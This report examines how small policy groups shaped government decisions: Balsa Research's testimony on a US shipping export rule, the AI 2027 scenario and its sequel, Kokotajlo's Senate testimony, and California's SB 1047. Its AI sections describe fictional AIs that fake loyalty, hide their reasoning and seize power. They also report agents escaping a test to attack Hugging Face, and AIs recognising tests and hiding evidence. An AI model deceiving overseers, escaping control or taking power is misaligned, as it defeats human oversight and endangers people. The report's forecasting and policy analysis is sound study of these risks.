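Balsa's best claim to have affected a government decision concerns a different shipping rule, which interrupted its work on the Jones Act.

Section 301 of the Trade Act lets the United States retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. In March 2024 five labour unions asked the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to use it against China, which now builds more than half the world's ships. USTR investigated and agreed that China had acted unfairly. In February 2025, USTR's *Proposed Action in Section 301 Investigation* (2025) invited comments on possible remedies.

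Most companies feared a proposed fee of millions of dollars each time a ship with links to Chinese shipyards delivered imports to an American port. USTR also proposed that a growing share of American exports, reaching 15% within seven years, would have to travel on US-flagged ships. Under an alternative requirement, 20% would have to travel on US-flagged ships that were also built in the United States.

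In Balsa Research's *Springtime in DC* (2025), Chen says she tried to avoid doing anything about the export rule because she was the only full-time employee and had other plans. She searched the trade press and the public comments for anyone who had noticed that the ships didn't exist. The car makers' trade group had only asked for a delay of at least seven years. The National Retail Federation had submitted a 60-page economic analysis backed by many industry associations. Its analysts conceded that the rule would in effect restrict exports, but their model included more than 125 container ships that didn't exist.

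Chen's own argument needed only simple arithmetic. In her testimony, *Section 301 Investigation of China's Targeting of the Maritime, Logistics, and Shipbuilding*, she said that 93 US-flagged ships were available for foreign trade and that together they could carry about 2.1% of 2023 US seaborne exports. (The Jones Act fleet also has 93 ships, but they are different ones.)

Suppose exporters want to send 100 tonnes abroad and US-flagged ships have room for 2.1 of them. If those ships must carry 15% of all exports, total exports can't exceed 14 tonnes, because 2.1 is 15% of 14. The other 86 tonnes can't be exported, even though foreign ships have room for them. Chen used the same method to calculate that exports would fall to 72% of their current level in the second year, when the required share was 3%. The alternative 20% rule would immediately cut them to about 10%.

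The calculation for the 20% rule is the stronger of the two. American yards finish only four or five large commercial ships a year, so new US-built ships could not have loosened the limit quickly. The 15% rule required only a US flag, which a foreign-built ship can take if it meets American rules on safety, ownership and crew. Chen left such ships out of her model, as she indirectly told the officials when she warned that Chinese yards might profit by building ships for Americans to reflag. Because ships could be reflagged, exports would probably have fallen by less than the 86% she calculated.

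Chen sent in a written comment on March 22 and asked to testify. That weekend she went to a maritime conference in Washington, where she showed her analysis to every industry representative she could find. Some were surprised by it, but none disputed the conclusion. A few told her that their organisations couldn't publicly oppose the rule because some members stood to gain from it.

### What the hearing record adds

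Official records support the basic account. USTR's *Section 301 Hearing Schedule* lists Chen on Panel 13, alongside several shipping companies. In USTR's transcript of the first day, *Public Hearing on Proposed Action in Section 301 Investigation* (2025), the chair says 61 witnesses are expected over two days and limits each to five minutes. Chen used her time to discuss only exports because much larger organisations were already criticising the port fees.

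The transcript also makes Balsa's contribution look less unusual. Two days before Chen was due to speak, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told the same hearing that China had built 359 large ocean-going ships in 2023 for every one built in the United States. He supported the proposals and wanted USTR to go further. So the officials already knew how few ships America builds. Chen could still add that a quota based on those ships would also limit everything else the country exported.

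According to Chen, only a handful of other witnesses objected to the export rule, and most of them spoke mainly about the port fees. The few who focused on exports talked about their own industries. Petrochemical companies, for example, pointed out that the United States has no chemical or gas tankers. Balsa got one question from the panel and answered it in writing after the hearing. The question, from the Commerce Department, was about the security implications of letting Chinese-built ships dock at American ports and did not concern the export limit.

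About a month later USTR dropped the export rule for everything except liquefied natural gas. From April 2029, 1% of liquefied gas exports would have to leave on US-built tankers, and the share would rise every year. No such tankers exist, so Balsa thought this could still shut down an export trade worth $30 billion to $40 billion a year. It had estimated that the original rule put around $600 billion of exports at risk.

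### One to three per cent of the credit

Chen wrote that Balsa could take "something like 1-3% of the credit" for the change. Few think tanks would publish such a low figure, and it is much more believable than a claim of victory. But it is one employee's guess about her own work, and she doesn't explain how she reached it. She also mentions that she and Mowshowitz disagree slightly about how much difference another Balsa submission would make.

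The 2% could be Balsa's share of the total effort by everyone who objected, or the amount by which Balsa raised the chance of a better rule. Only the second is counterfactual influence in the strict sense. If dozens of other objections would have been enough anyway, Balsa could have done 2% of the work without affecting the rule.

If Balsa's figures are right, cutting the probability of losing $600 billion in annual exports by one percentage point is worth $6 billion of exports a year, and the whole organisation costs $143,000. Calculations like this persuade people to donate to tiny policy groups. But this one depends heavily on the assumption that the government would have enforced the rule, and a president who watched nine tenths of the country's seaborne exports stop would surely have suspended it within weeks.

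USTR's summary of the comments, which Balsa quotes, makes it hard to single out any one contributor. Some commenters warned that exports would fall. Several thought the timetable unachievable, and most of those pointed to "insufficient capacity of U.S. ships". Chen replies that the others saw a shortage in their own sector but missed that it applied to everyone. That seems broadly right from her account of the hearing, but an official who heard the same complaint from gas exporters, chemical companies and shipowners could have inferred that the shortage was general.

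In terms of the five degrees of influence, the wording of a rule changed in the direction Balsa wanted, and Balsa was among those who asked for the change. Only the officials who rewrote the rule could say whether it would have changed anyway.

Balsa's later accounts are less careful. In its fundraising letter at the end of 2025, Balsa wrote that the proposal was "basically entirely axed", at least partly because of its research and outreach, and left out the estimate of 1% to 3%. The summary on its website contains a worse error, that the rule would have capped exports at roughly 2% of current volumes. The ships could carry 2%, but Chen had testified that exports would fall to about 10%. They would fall to 2% only if every shipping operator neglected to file some paperwork that reduced its obligation from 100% to 20%.

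Chen also applied the 2% figure to two different groups of ships. In her testimony it described US-flagged ships in foreign trade, wherever they were built. In the blog post it described US-built ships, most of which serve Jones Act routes and would have had to stop serving Alaska and Hawaii to carry exports. The two fleets may well have similar capacity, but a reader can't tell from what Balsa wrote. Her prepared answers also put one shipyard in San Jose on one page and in San Diego, the correct city, on another. These problems don't justify the original rule, but they do suggest that a think tank is more likely to make mistakes when one person does the research, writes the comment, gives the testimony and checks the sums.

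After the revision, Balsa sent USTR a second comment, on a 100% tariff on Chinese parts for port cranes. Chen argued that American ports would respond by buying whole cranes from China instead of from allied countries, since no American company makes them. In November 2025 a trade deal between President Trump and China suspended all the measures for a year. The deal would probably have suspended the original export rule too if that rule had survived until then.

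### Analysis or advocacy

When Mowshowitz announced Balsa, a forum commenter who worked in one of the areas of government he hoped to reform worried about the tone of his posts on policy failures, which were strongly worded and sometimes derisive. The commenter expected him to use Balsa's resources to publicise failures and push for changes rather than to do impartial analysis, and feared this would politicise the subjects it touched. Mowshowitz himself wrote in the FAQ that Balsa was most likely to fail by becoming "just another partisan advocacy group".

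Judging by its published work, Balsa hasn't become partisan. It testified against a Republican administration's proposal, and Americans for Prosperity, whose politics are strongly opposed to those of the unions that started the case, cites it as a source on shipbuilding. Most of Balsa's output is dry, consisting of fleet statistics and ship movements.

It is less clear whether Balsa is impartial. It describes itself on its website as "not an advocacy organization" and promises to change its views if the evidence warrants it, but it told donors in the fundraising letter that their money would support its "policy advocacy". Chen wrote in 2025 of working towards the "actual repeal" of the Jones Act, and the letter describes further academic studies as a way to strengthen the case for reform. An organisation with a firm view can still report honestly, but a sceptical congressional aide would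 want to see how Balsa handles a study that finds the Act less harmful than expected. Balsa has not yet had such a result to publish.

### The Jones Act waiver of 2026

In March 2026, Balsa got at least part of the political opportunity it had been waiting for. War with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil supplies pass through the strait, according to *The US paper fleet* (Bazilian, Matisek and colleagues, 2026). On March 17, at the Defense Department's request, the Department of Homeland Security waived the Jones Act for hundreds of energy and farm products. Lewis, in *Washington Watch*, calls it one of the broadest waivers in the history of such laws. The government later extended the waiver to November 15.

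Other factors can explain this decision without Balsa. In a statement gCaptain quoted before the waiver, the White House cited national defence and the need to keep fuel and agricultural goods moving. Seven maritime labour organisations lobbied against the waiver. The law already allowed waivers, so officials didn't need a new bill, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had been making the case against the Jones Act for years.

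The episode also tested Balsa's plan to have everything ready for a crisis. In 2022 Mowshowitz had advised reformers to be "the one offering a Something" when an emergency forces politicians to act. When an emergency came three and a half years later, Balsa still had a draft bill on its to-do list, and its work on the export rule had delayed the policy binder. These delays may not have mattered in March, when a temporary waiver was enough, but they would matter if Congress took up permanent repeal.

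While the waiver was still running, Balsa Research reported that it had repeated its study of where Jones Act ships go and found no impact from the waiver voyages. A Jones Act operator, however, had told Argus, which covers energy markets, that it had already lost two contracts because of the waiver. Both could be right, because Jones Act ships usually work under contracts lasting several years, so their movements might look normal for months while their owners lost future business.

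The waiver has given both sides new evidence. No Jones Act ship can carry bulk propane, so Puerto Rico could not buy it from the US mainland and had imported it from as far away as Chile. Under the waiver, it received American propane. The Cato Institute regards such voyages as proof that the law had suppressed trade, and Balsa has published preliminary findings on the same question. The consultancy Navigistics replied in an industry-commissioned report that US-flagged ships were available for about 87% of the voyages and that 23% of the ships used had been built in China. Even if the 87% figure is right, no American ship could have carried some of the cargoes, including propane.

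Balsa's staff believe that market forces and outside pressure will eventually end the Jones Act whatever Balsa does. If so, Balsa's work can improve what replaces the law or bring the change sooner, but Balsa could claim little credit for the law's end.

The academic studies were supposed to be Balsa's most distinctive contribution, and its staff expected papers from both teams in 2026. Balsa's *Publications* page includes work from 2026 but neither paper. The website's front page, updated after the government extended the waiver to November, features the staff's own work on the waiver but no results from the economists. For now, the most informative new data on the Jones Act come from an emergency that Balsa neither caused nor predicted.

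## Forecasts written as stories: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has tried to reach people who had no particular reason to think about superhuman AI, whereas Balsa's staff write for officials already working on shipping rules. His best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a story about the near future in dated chapters. Seven weeks after it came out, Vice President JD Vance said on a New York Times podcast that he had read it.

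The writer of this kind of scenario starts from the present, decides what will most probably happen over the next few months, treats that as fact, and repeats the process from there. Someone who argues in the abstract that companies may lose control of AI leaves readers to imagine how, whereas a scenario writer has to decide which company loses control, in which month, and how the President responds. Readers remember a sequence of events more easily than a chain of premises, and those who disagree can point to the month where they think the story goes wrong.

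Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to be entirely right. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said it is still worth working through specific possibilities, even unlikely ones.

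Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, but tends to make it more convincing to readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its question described only one of the ways a break could happen.

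### From forum posts to OpenAI

Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013 and was posting forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, by 2018. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs his views from old posts. In 2018 he thought there was an even chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) by about 2070. By November 2020, after he began to understand how reliably language models improved with size, he had moved the date to around 2030.

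In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story about AI. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw models that reason in writing before they answer, $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports, all more than a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He joined the governance team and wrote detailed internal reports on how a race to AGI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He left in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely.

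He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, to write a longer sequel to the 2021 story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the team. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting competition run by the research organisation RAND. Thomas Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group whose model bill Mowshowitz reviewed. Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware, and Jonas Vollmer came from an investment firm. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, volunteered to rewrite the team's drafts in a livelier style and brought a large readership.

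### The story

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a website of about 50 pages. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

Most of the story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025 it sells AI agents that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. It is also building data centres that can train a model with about a thousand times the computing power used for GPT-4. It focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its Agent-1 speeds up work on better algorithms by 50%.

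China's leader reacts in mid-2026 by merging the country's AI research into one national effort, with a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant. Late that year a cheap version of Agent-1 starts doing the work of junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

In January 2027 Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps secret, triples the speed of the company's research. Chinese spies steal the model in February, copying its file in small pieces in under two hours. Two breakthroughs in March lead to Agent-3. One lets the AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer easily read its reasoning. In the other, OpenBrain gives a model extra time and computing power to produce better answers, trains a new model to produce those answers quickly, and repeats the process.

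In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Its research on algorithms goes only four times faster, because coding is just one part of the work. The safety team sees fewer lies from the company's AI, Agent-3, as training goes on, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

The story splits in the autumn of 2027, when the public learns that OpenBrain's latest system appears to be pursuing its own aims. In the "race" ending, a committee of officials and executives keeps using it for fear of falling behind China. The AIs pretend to be loyal until people have handed them enough power, then kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts that system down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a handful of people control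 the most powerful technology ever made. The team wrote the race ending first, and said neither ending was a recommendation.

### Where the dates came from

The timing depends mainly on when a company first has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The team estimated this date from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR compares AI models with skilled people on software tasks to work out how long a task each model can complete. This length, called the time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

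The team's forecast needed models that could do tasks that would take a person years, so each doubling in task length had to be quicker than the last. If the length had instead doubled every four months, starting from one-hour tasks in March 2025, six doublings would have brought it to only 64 hours, or about a week and a half of work, by March 2027.

The forecast depends much more on this assumed acceleration than on how good AI was in 2025. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, because 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. The curve reaches infinity at that point whether the AI began with tasks of one hour or one second.

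A pseudonymous critic went through the model in 2025 and challenged the case for acceleration, along with much else. The critic also noticed that a graph the team had posted on social media didn't match a typical run of its own model. The team apologised for the graph, dropped one of its arguments for acceleration and agreed that one of its benchmarks might not belong in the model. It defended some of its other guesses as better than the alternatives. In July 2025 it made corrections that pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. (A median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance.)

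At publication, Lifland's own median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected that the model had left things out. The more serious criticism is that readers who found the story convincing mostly saw a precise trajectory, and few would have known how much of it came from judgment.

### What Vance said about it

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the May 15 episode of his New York Times podcast, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about the forecast. His next guest was Vice President JD Vance, whose episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), came out on May 21.

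Douthat said that his previous guest had prophesied imminent doom, and asked how much Vance worried about AI's less apocalyptic effects. Vance was relaxed about jobs and expected fairly slow change, with truck drivers working better hours and getting more sleep. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about waking up in a world with no cybersecurity. Then he said, unprompted, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name *AI 2027*, but he almost certainly meant it.

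Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He also said that the American government wasn't equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

Admirers of *AI 2027* see this as a rare success for a single piece of writing, because a tiny nonprofit got the vice president to read its work within weeks. Washington had spent a decade treating each new technology as a contest with China, and a politician who knew only that view would probably have rejected a pause out of hand. Vance treated a pause as possible but saw a serious difficulty in that China might not stop, a problem that anyone who wants a treaty also has to solve.

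Sceptics reply that Vance gave the standard argument against pausing. If policymakers must choose between a pause and beating China, they will always choose to beat China, and *AI 2027* describes at length how Chinese spies steal American AI. Vance's relaxed view of jobs also contradicts the central forecast, in which AI overtakes people at every task within about two years, so he seems to have read it without believing it. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* criticised his answers as abstract and evasive about the downsides, though it gave him credit for engaging with the subject at all.

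The sceptics have the stronger case on whether the scenario changed decisions. The administration spent the rest of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, roughly the opposite of what someone frightened by *AI 2027* would do. But the scenario was clearly read, which is the first degree of influence, and it probably reached the second. Douthat might never have asked the vice president about pausing AI if he hadn't just interviewed Kokotajlo.

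### How the predictions have turned out

Because the story included numerical predictions, the team could check them against what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the story took about a year and a half in reality.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. The scenario put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual gap was two months at most.

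Other forecasters made similar mistakes. The team compared its results with a survey of forecasters, which it later analysed with two other groups in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned.

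The next assessment, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a higher figure, 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team had removed some older predictions, including its inaccurate ones for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Numerically, the team was furthest off on public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all on the survey measure it had chosen. It was also clearly wrong about Chinese policy. As far as the team could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI companies or given them overwhelming priority. Chinese models were about seven months behind, though, close to the six months in the story.

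In one respect, events moved faster than in AI 2027. In the story, OpenBrain's testers find in January 2027 that Agent-2 could probably hack into other computers and copy itself there if it escaped. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents did escape from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. The table gives the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for AGI, except that the April 2026 figures are calculated from the shift reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

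| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The team complained that the newspapers had confused its most likely year with its medians. In April 2025 the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but both men's medians were already later. The complaint is fair, although the team had named its story after the earlier date and admits that it didn't display the medians prominently. Most readers took the year in the title as the prediction because it was easy to remember and repeat.

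The team shortened its forecasts again in April 2026 because AI had improved at coding faster than the team expected. It has since relied less on time horizons. The AI Futures Project admits that people disagree about how fast the time-horizon trend accelerates "in a way that can lead to vastly different predictions". It now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up human programmers and extrapolate from that.

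In his version, Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. If their speed without AI is 1, that is a gain of 1. He thinks the gain doubles every five months, and that when it reaches 19, or twenty times normal speed, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so he would expect this in the middle of 2028.

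The result depends heavily on the initial guess at the speedup. METR measured a speedup of at most 1.2 times, though it thought its method biased the figure downwards. Starting from that figure, the same calculation gives about 33 months. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at around four times, which would give 13 months. This method therefore gives a range from late 2027 to 2029, even if Kokotajlo is right about everything else.

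### Testing a policy by writing it out

The team spent most of the year before July 2026 on a sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). This time they described what they think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

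In August, Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare the method he calls "scenario scrutiny", which involves writing down, year by year, who would do what under a plan and how everyone else would react. Many plans sound sensible until somebody does this. He took the idea partly from military war games. In a rehearsal before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the American side hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the attackers. His colleagues set the result aside because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way.

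By 2028 in the story, AI dominates the presidential election and the candidates argue over five options. From fastest to slowest, they are:

- **Plan D:** race ahead as fast as possible.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months for safety, while staying ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** do the same, and also hold China back with strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A:** make a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly, with each side able to check on the other.
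- **Plan S:** shut it all down.

Under Plan A, the countries that make AI chips send all new ones to two kinds of data centre. The first kind only answers users' questions, and its traffic stays private. Engineers limit the connections between its chips so that nobody can efficiently train a new model there. Companies do their research and training in the second kind, with inspectors from several countries present, and publish all of it. Each government could then see whether the other was cheating. Companies in other countries could also catch up, which the team wants because it fears that one company or one government will control all the most powerful AI.

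One danger in the plan grows over several years, because the world keeps building data centres while the deal holds and might end up with a hundred times as much computing power. If the deal then collapses, perhaps over Taiwan, the race starts again with all those chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times faster, so a hundred times the power would make it about nine times faster.

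The team proposes fitting the new data centres with kill switches that either government can use. If nobody trusts the switches, a cruder option is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

This work is useful because a list of principles would probably not have revealed the problem. But the method has an obvious weakness in that the same people write the plan, the American response and the Chinese one, and they openly assume that the government takes their advice. Kokotajlo would like to see proper war games next, with someone assigned to break the plan.

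Within a month, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story until China signs. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also concedes that the AI researcher Richard Ngo may be right to object to the team's constant talk of a race with China. Ngo argues that such talk reinforces the belief that somebody can win, when the team itself expects the winner to lose control of its AI. Vance's answer in Rome is a good example of what worries Ngo.

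By August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that governments would choose Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He made these changes after the attack on Hugging Face. He was also encouraged by a petition, broadly endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which 1,000 AI company employees said governments should be able to slow AI development. His scenario may have influenced some of the signatories, but he gave no evidence that it had.

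### The Senate testimony

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo spoke for five minutes to the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, chaired by Josh Hawley. He published the text two days later as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance that these companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then, he said, be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on.

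He also argued that people are losing the ability to notice when an AI has the wrong aims. AIs increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test proves little. Their written reasoning reveals less than it used to, as he had predicted. They are also becoming such good hackers that they might be able to hide the evidence.

The first of his two requests was for much more transparency. He said METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs.

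The second was to move computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for this research. Cutting that to 10%, for example, would slow the race and free computing power for customers and safety work. The heads of several companies had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Kokotajlo said that if they meant it, progress towards automated research should visibly slow.

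Neither request depends on China, which fits his second thoughts about *AI 2040*. The second would be difficult to turn into law, because the law would need a definition of AI research that excludes safety research, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work. If Congress did pass such a law, his forecast might well not come true. The team now says that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a forecast that failed because people heeded the warning wouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable, but it will make the forecasts harder to judge if governments start to intervene.

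Kokotajlo made the case in public again two months later, on November 27, when Patel (2026) brought him together with Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Although Patel had expected a debate, the two agreed that even a chance of about 20% calls for a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

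## Turning arguments into bills, plans and government jobs

Kokotajlo asked the Senate for two things in September 2026, which someone would still have to turn into law. A writer's idea usually enters an official text when an outside group drafts the wording and finds a politician to sponsor it, or when the writer takes a government job and drafts it there.

California's legislature considered two bills on frontier AI in 2024 and 2025 and published each version, which makes it possible to see how outsiders help draft legislation. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, attacked the first bill and supported the second. In between, he worked at the White House, where he wrote much of its AI plan.

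### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Alexander recalls in *SB 1047* that someone once asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. Months later, she heard that he had taken her explanation to heart. The New York Times traced the bill to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco that Wiener had attended. In both accounts, Wiener learned about the danger in conversation with people close to the writers, rather than from a newsletter.

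In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it, supply expertise and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They later issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. Encode Justice began as a youth movement on AI. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group with no particular interest in extinction risk. Its main contribution was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own.

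The legislature changed the bill many times, and *Guide to SB 1047* (Mowshowitz, 2024) went through the final version clause by clause. That version covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million of computing power to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish it with some redactions and follow it. It would also have had to be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, get an outside audit each year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have given whistleblowers legal protection and required companies renting out very large amounts of computing power to check who their customers were.

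The bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm, which meant mass casualties from, for example, a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting on its own. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and a court decides what it requires in each case. The attorney general could have asked a judge to block a dangerous release, but could have sought large fines only after a disaster or when one was imminent. Those fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

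### Ball against Mowshowitz

Few people noticed the bill at first. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Mowshowitz writes that the uproar began with a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack that spring. Ball was among the earliest and most persistent objectors.

Ball set out his case in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He thought Wiener had written the bill to satisfy a small group who fear extinction, and he called parts of it "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". His practical objection was that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that nobody could use their models for serious crimes, which no maker of a general-purpose tool can promise. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have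 founded Apple if they had faced prison over what customers did with their computers.

In May, in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, Ball discussed the new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It would be funded by fees and fines from the companies it oversaw, help write jury instructions for perjury cases, and have some power to widen its own jurisdiction. He also pointed out that a legislative committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. He was especially worried about open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers can't monitor users or cut them off, so he thought the bill would effectively prohibit the most capable open models.

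Mowshowitz had been answering Ball since February. He replied that the bill required only reasonable assurance, a familiar auditing term for something well short of a guarantee, and that perjury requires a deliberate lie. The shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, so in practice it exempted open models. He considered that exemption a serious danger, because nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be harmful.

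Mowshowitz read the bill more accurately than most of its critics, and Ball overstated what developers had to promise under penalty of perjury. But Ball also predicted that a regulator with its own income and a vague mandate would expand, and a close reading of the bill can't refute that prediction. Although both men dislike most regulation, Mowshowitz supported this bill because he thought the danger was extreme and the burden small. In August he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

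### Whose suggestions reached the text

The best evidence that a newsletter changed SB 1047 concerns a clause on modified models. The early version of the bill made a company that released an open model responsible for anything others built from it. If one company had used 100 units of computing power to train an open model, and a second had used another 1,000 to make it far more capable, the first would have been responsible for the result.

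Several critics spotted this in the spring of 2024. Mowshowitz agreed it was a real flaw and suggested that once someone had added computing power worth 10%, 25% or 50% of the original amount, the new model would be theirs. In June, Wiener amended the bill to set the cut-off at 25%. Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this was "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". The amendments also adopted his ideas for indexing the damage figures to inflation and for a better way to judge whether a model had made a crime easier.

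Wiener's staff may have read him, but they could also have got the idea from Dan Hendrycks or from the critics who found the problem. Hendrycks had publicly made a similar suggestion about modified models, and the Center for AI Safety, which he founded, was sponsoring the bill. By August the legislature had replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold of $10 million.

Mowshowitz hated another change in the June amendments. Until then, the bill had covered a model that either used 10^26 operations or performed as well as one that did. Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. Computing gets cheaper every year, so $100 million would have bought an increasingly powerful model, and the bill would have covered less and less. Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill for the change.

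Ball's objections fared better over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption that developers could claim only by swearing that their model was safe. In August another committee removed the criminal penalties and the Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board with much less power.

Anthropic's letter to the legislature is again a better-documented explanation. The company offered to support the bill if it was amended, and abolishing the division was one of its requests. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with many of the final changes. It could offer its endorsement in return, whereas Ball was arguing that the bill shouldn't pass. His articles probably made the concessions easier to demand, since legislators were hearing the same complaints from several sources. Still, the bill's author got less of what he wanted from the final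 text than his opponents did, which counts against describing SB 1047 as the product of a small and powerful group of doomsayers.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after the amendments. Supporters and opponents agreed on the wording of a poll, which found that 62% of Californians favoured the bill and 25% opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

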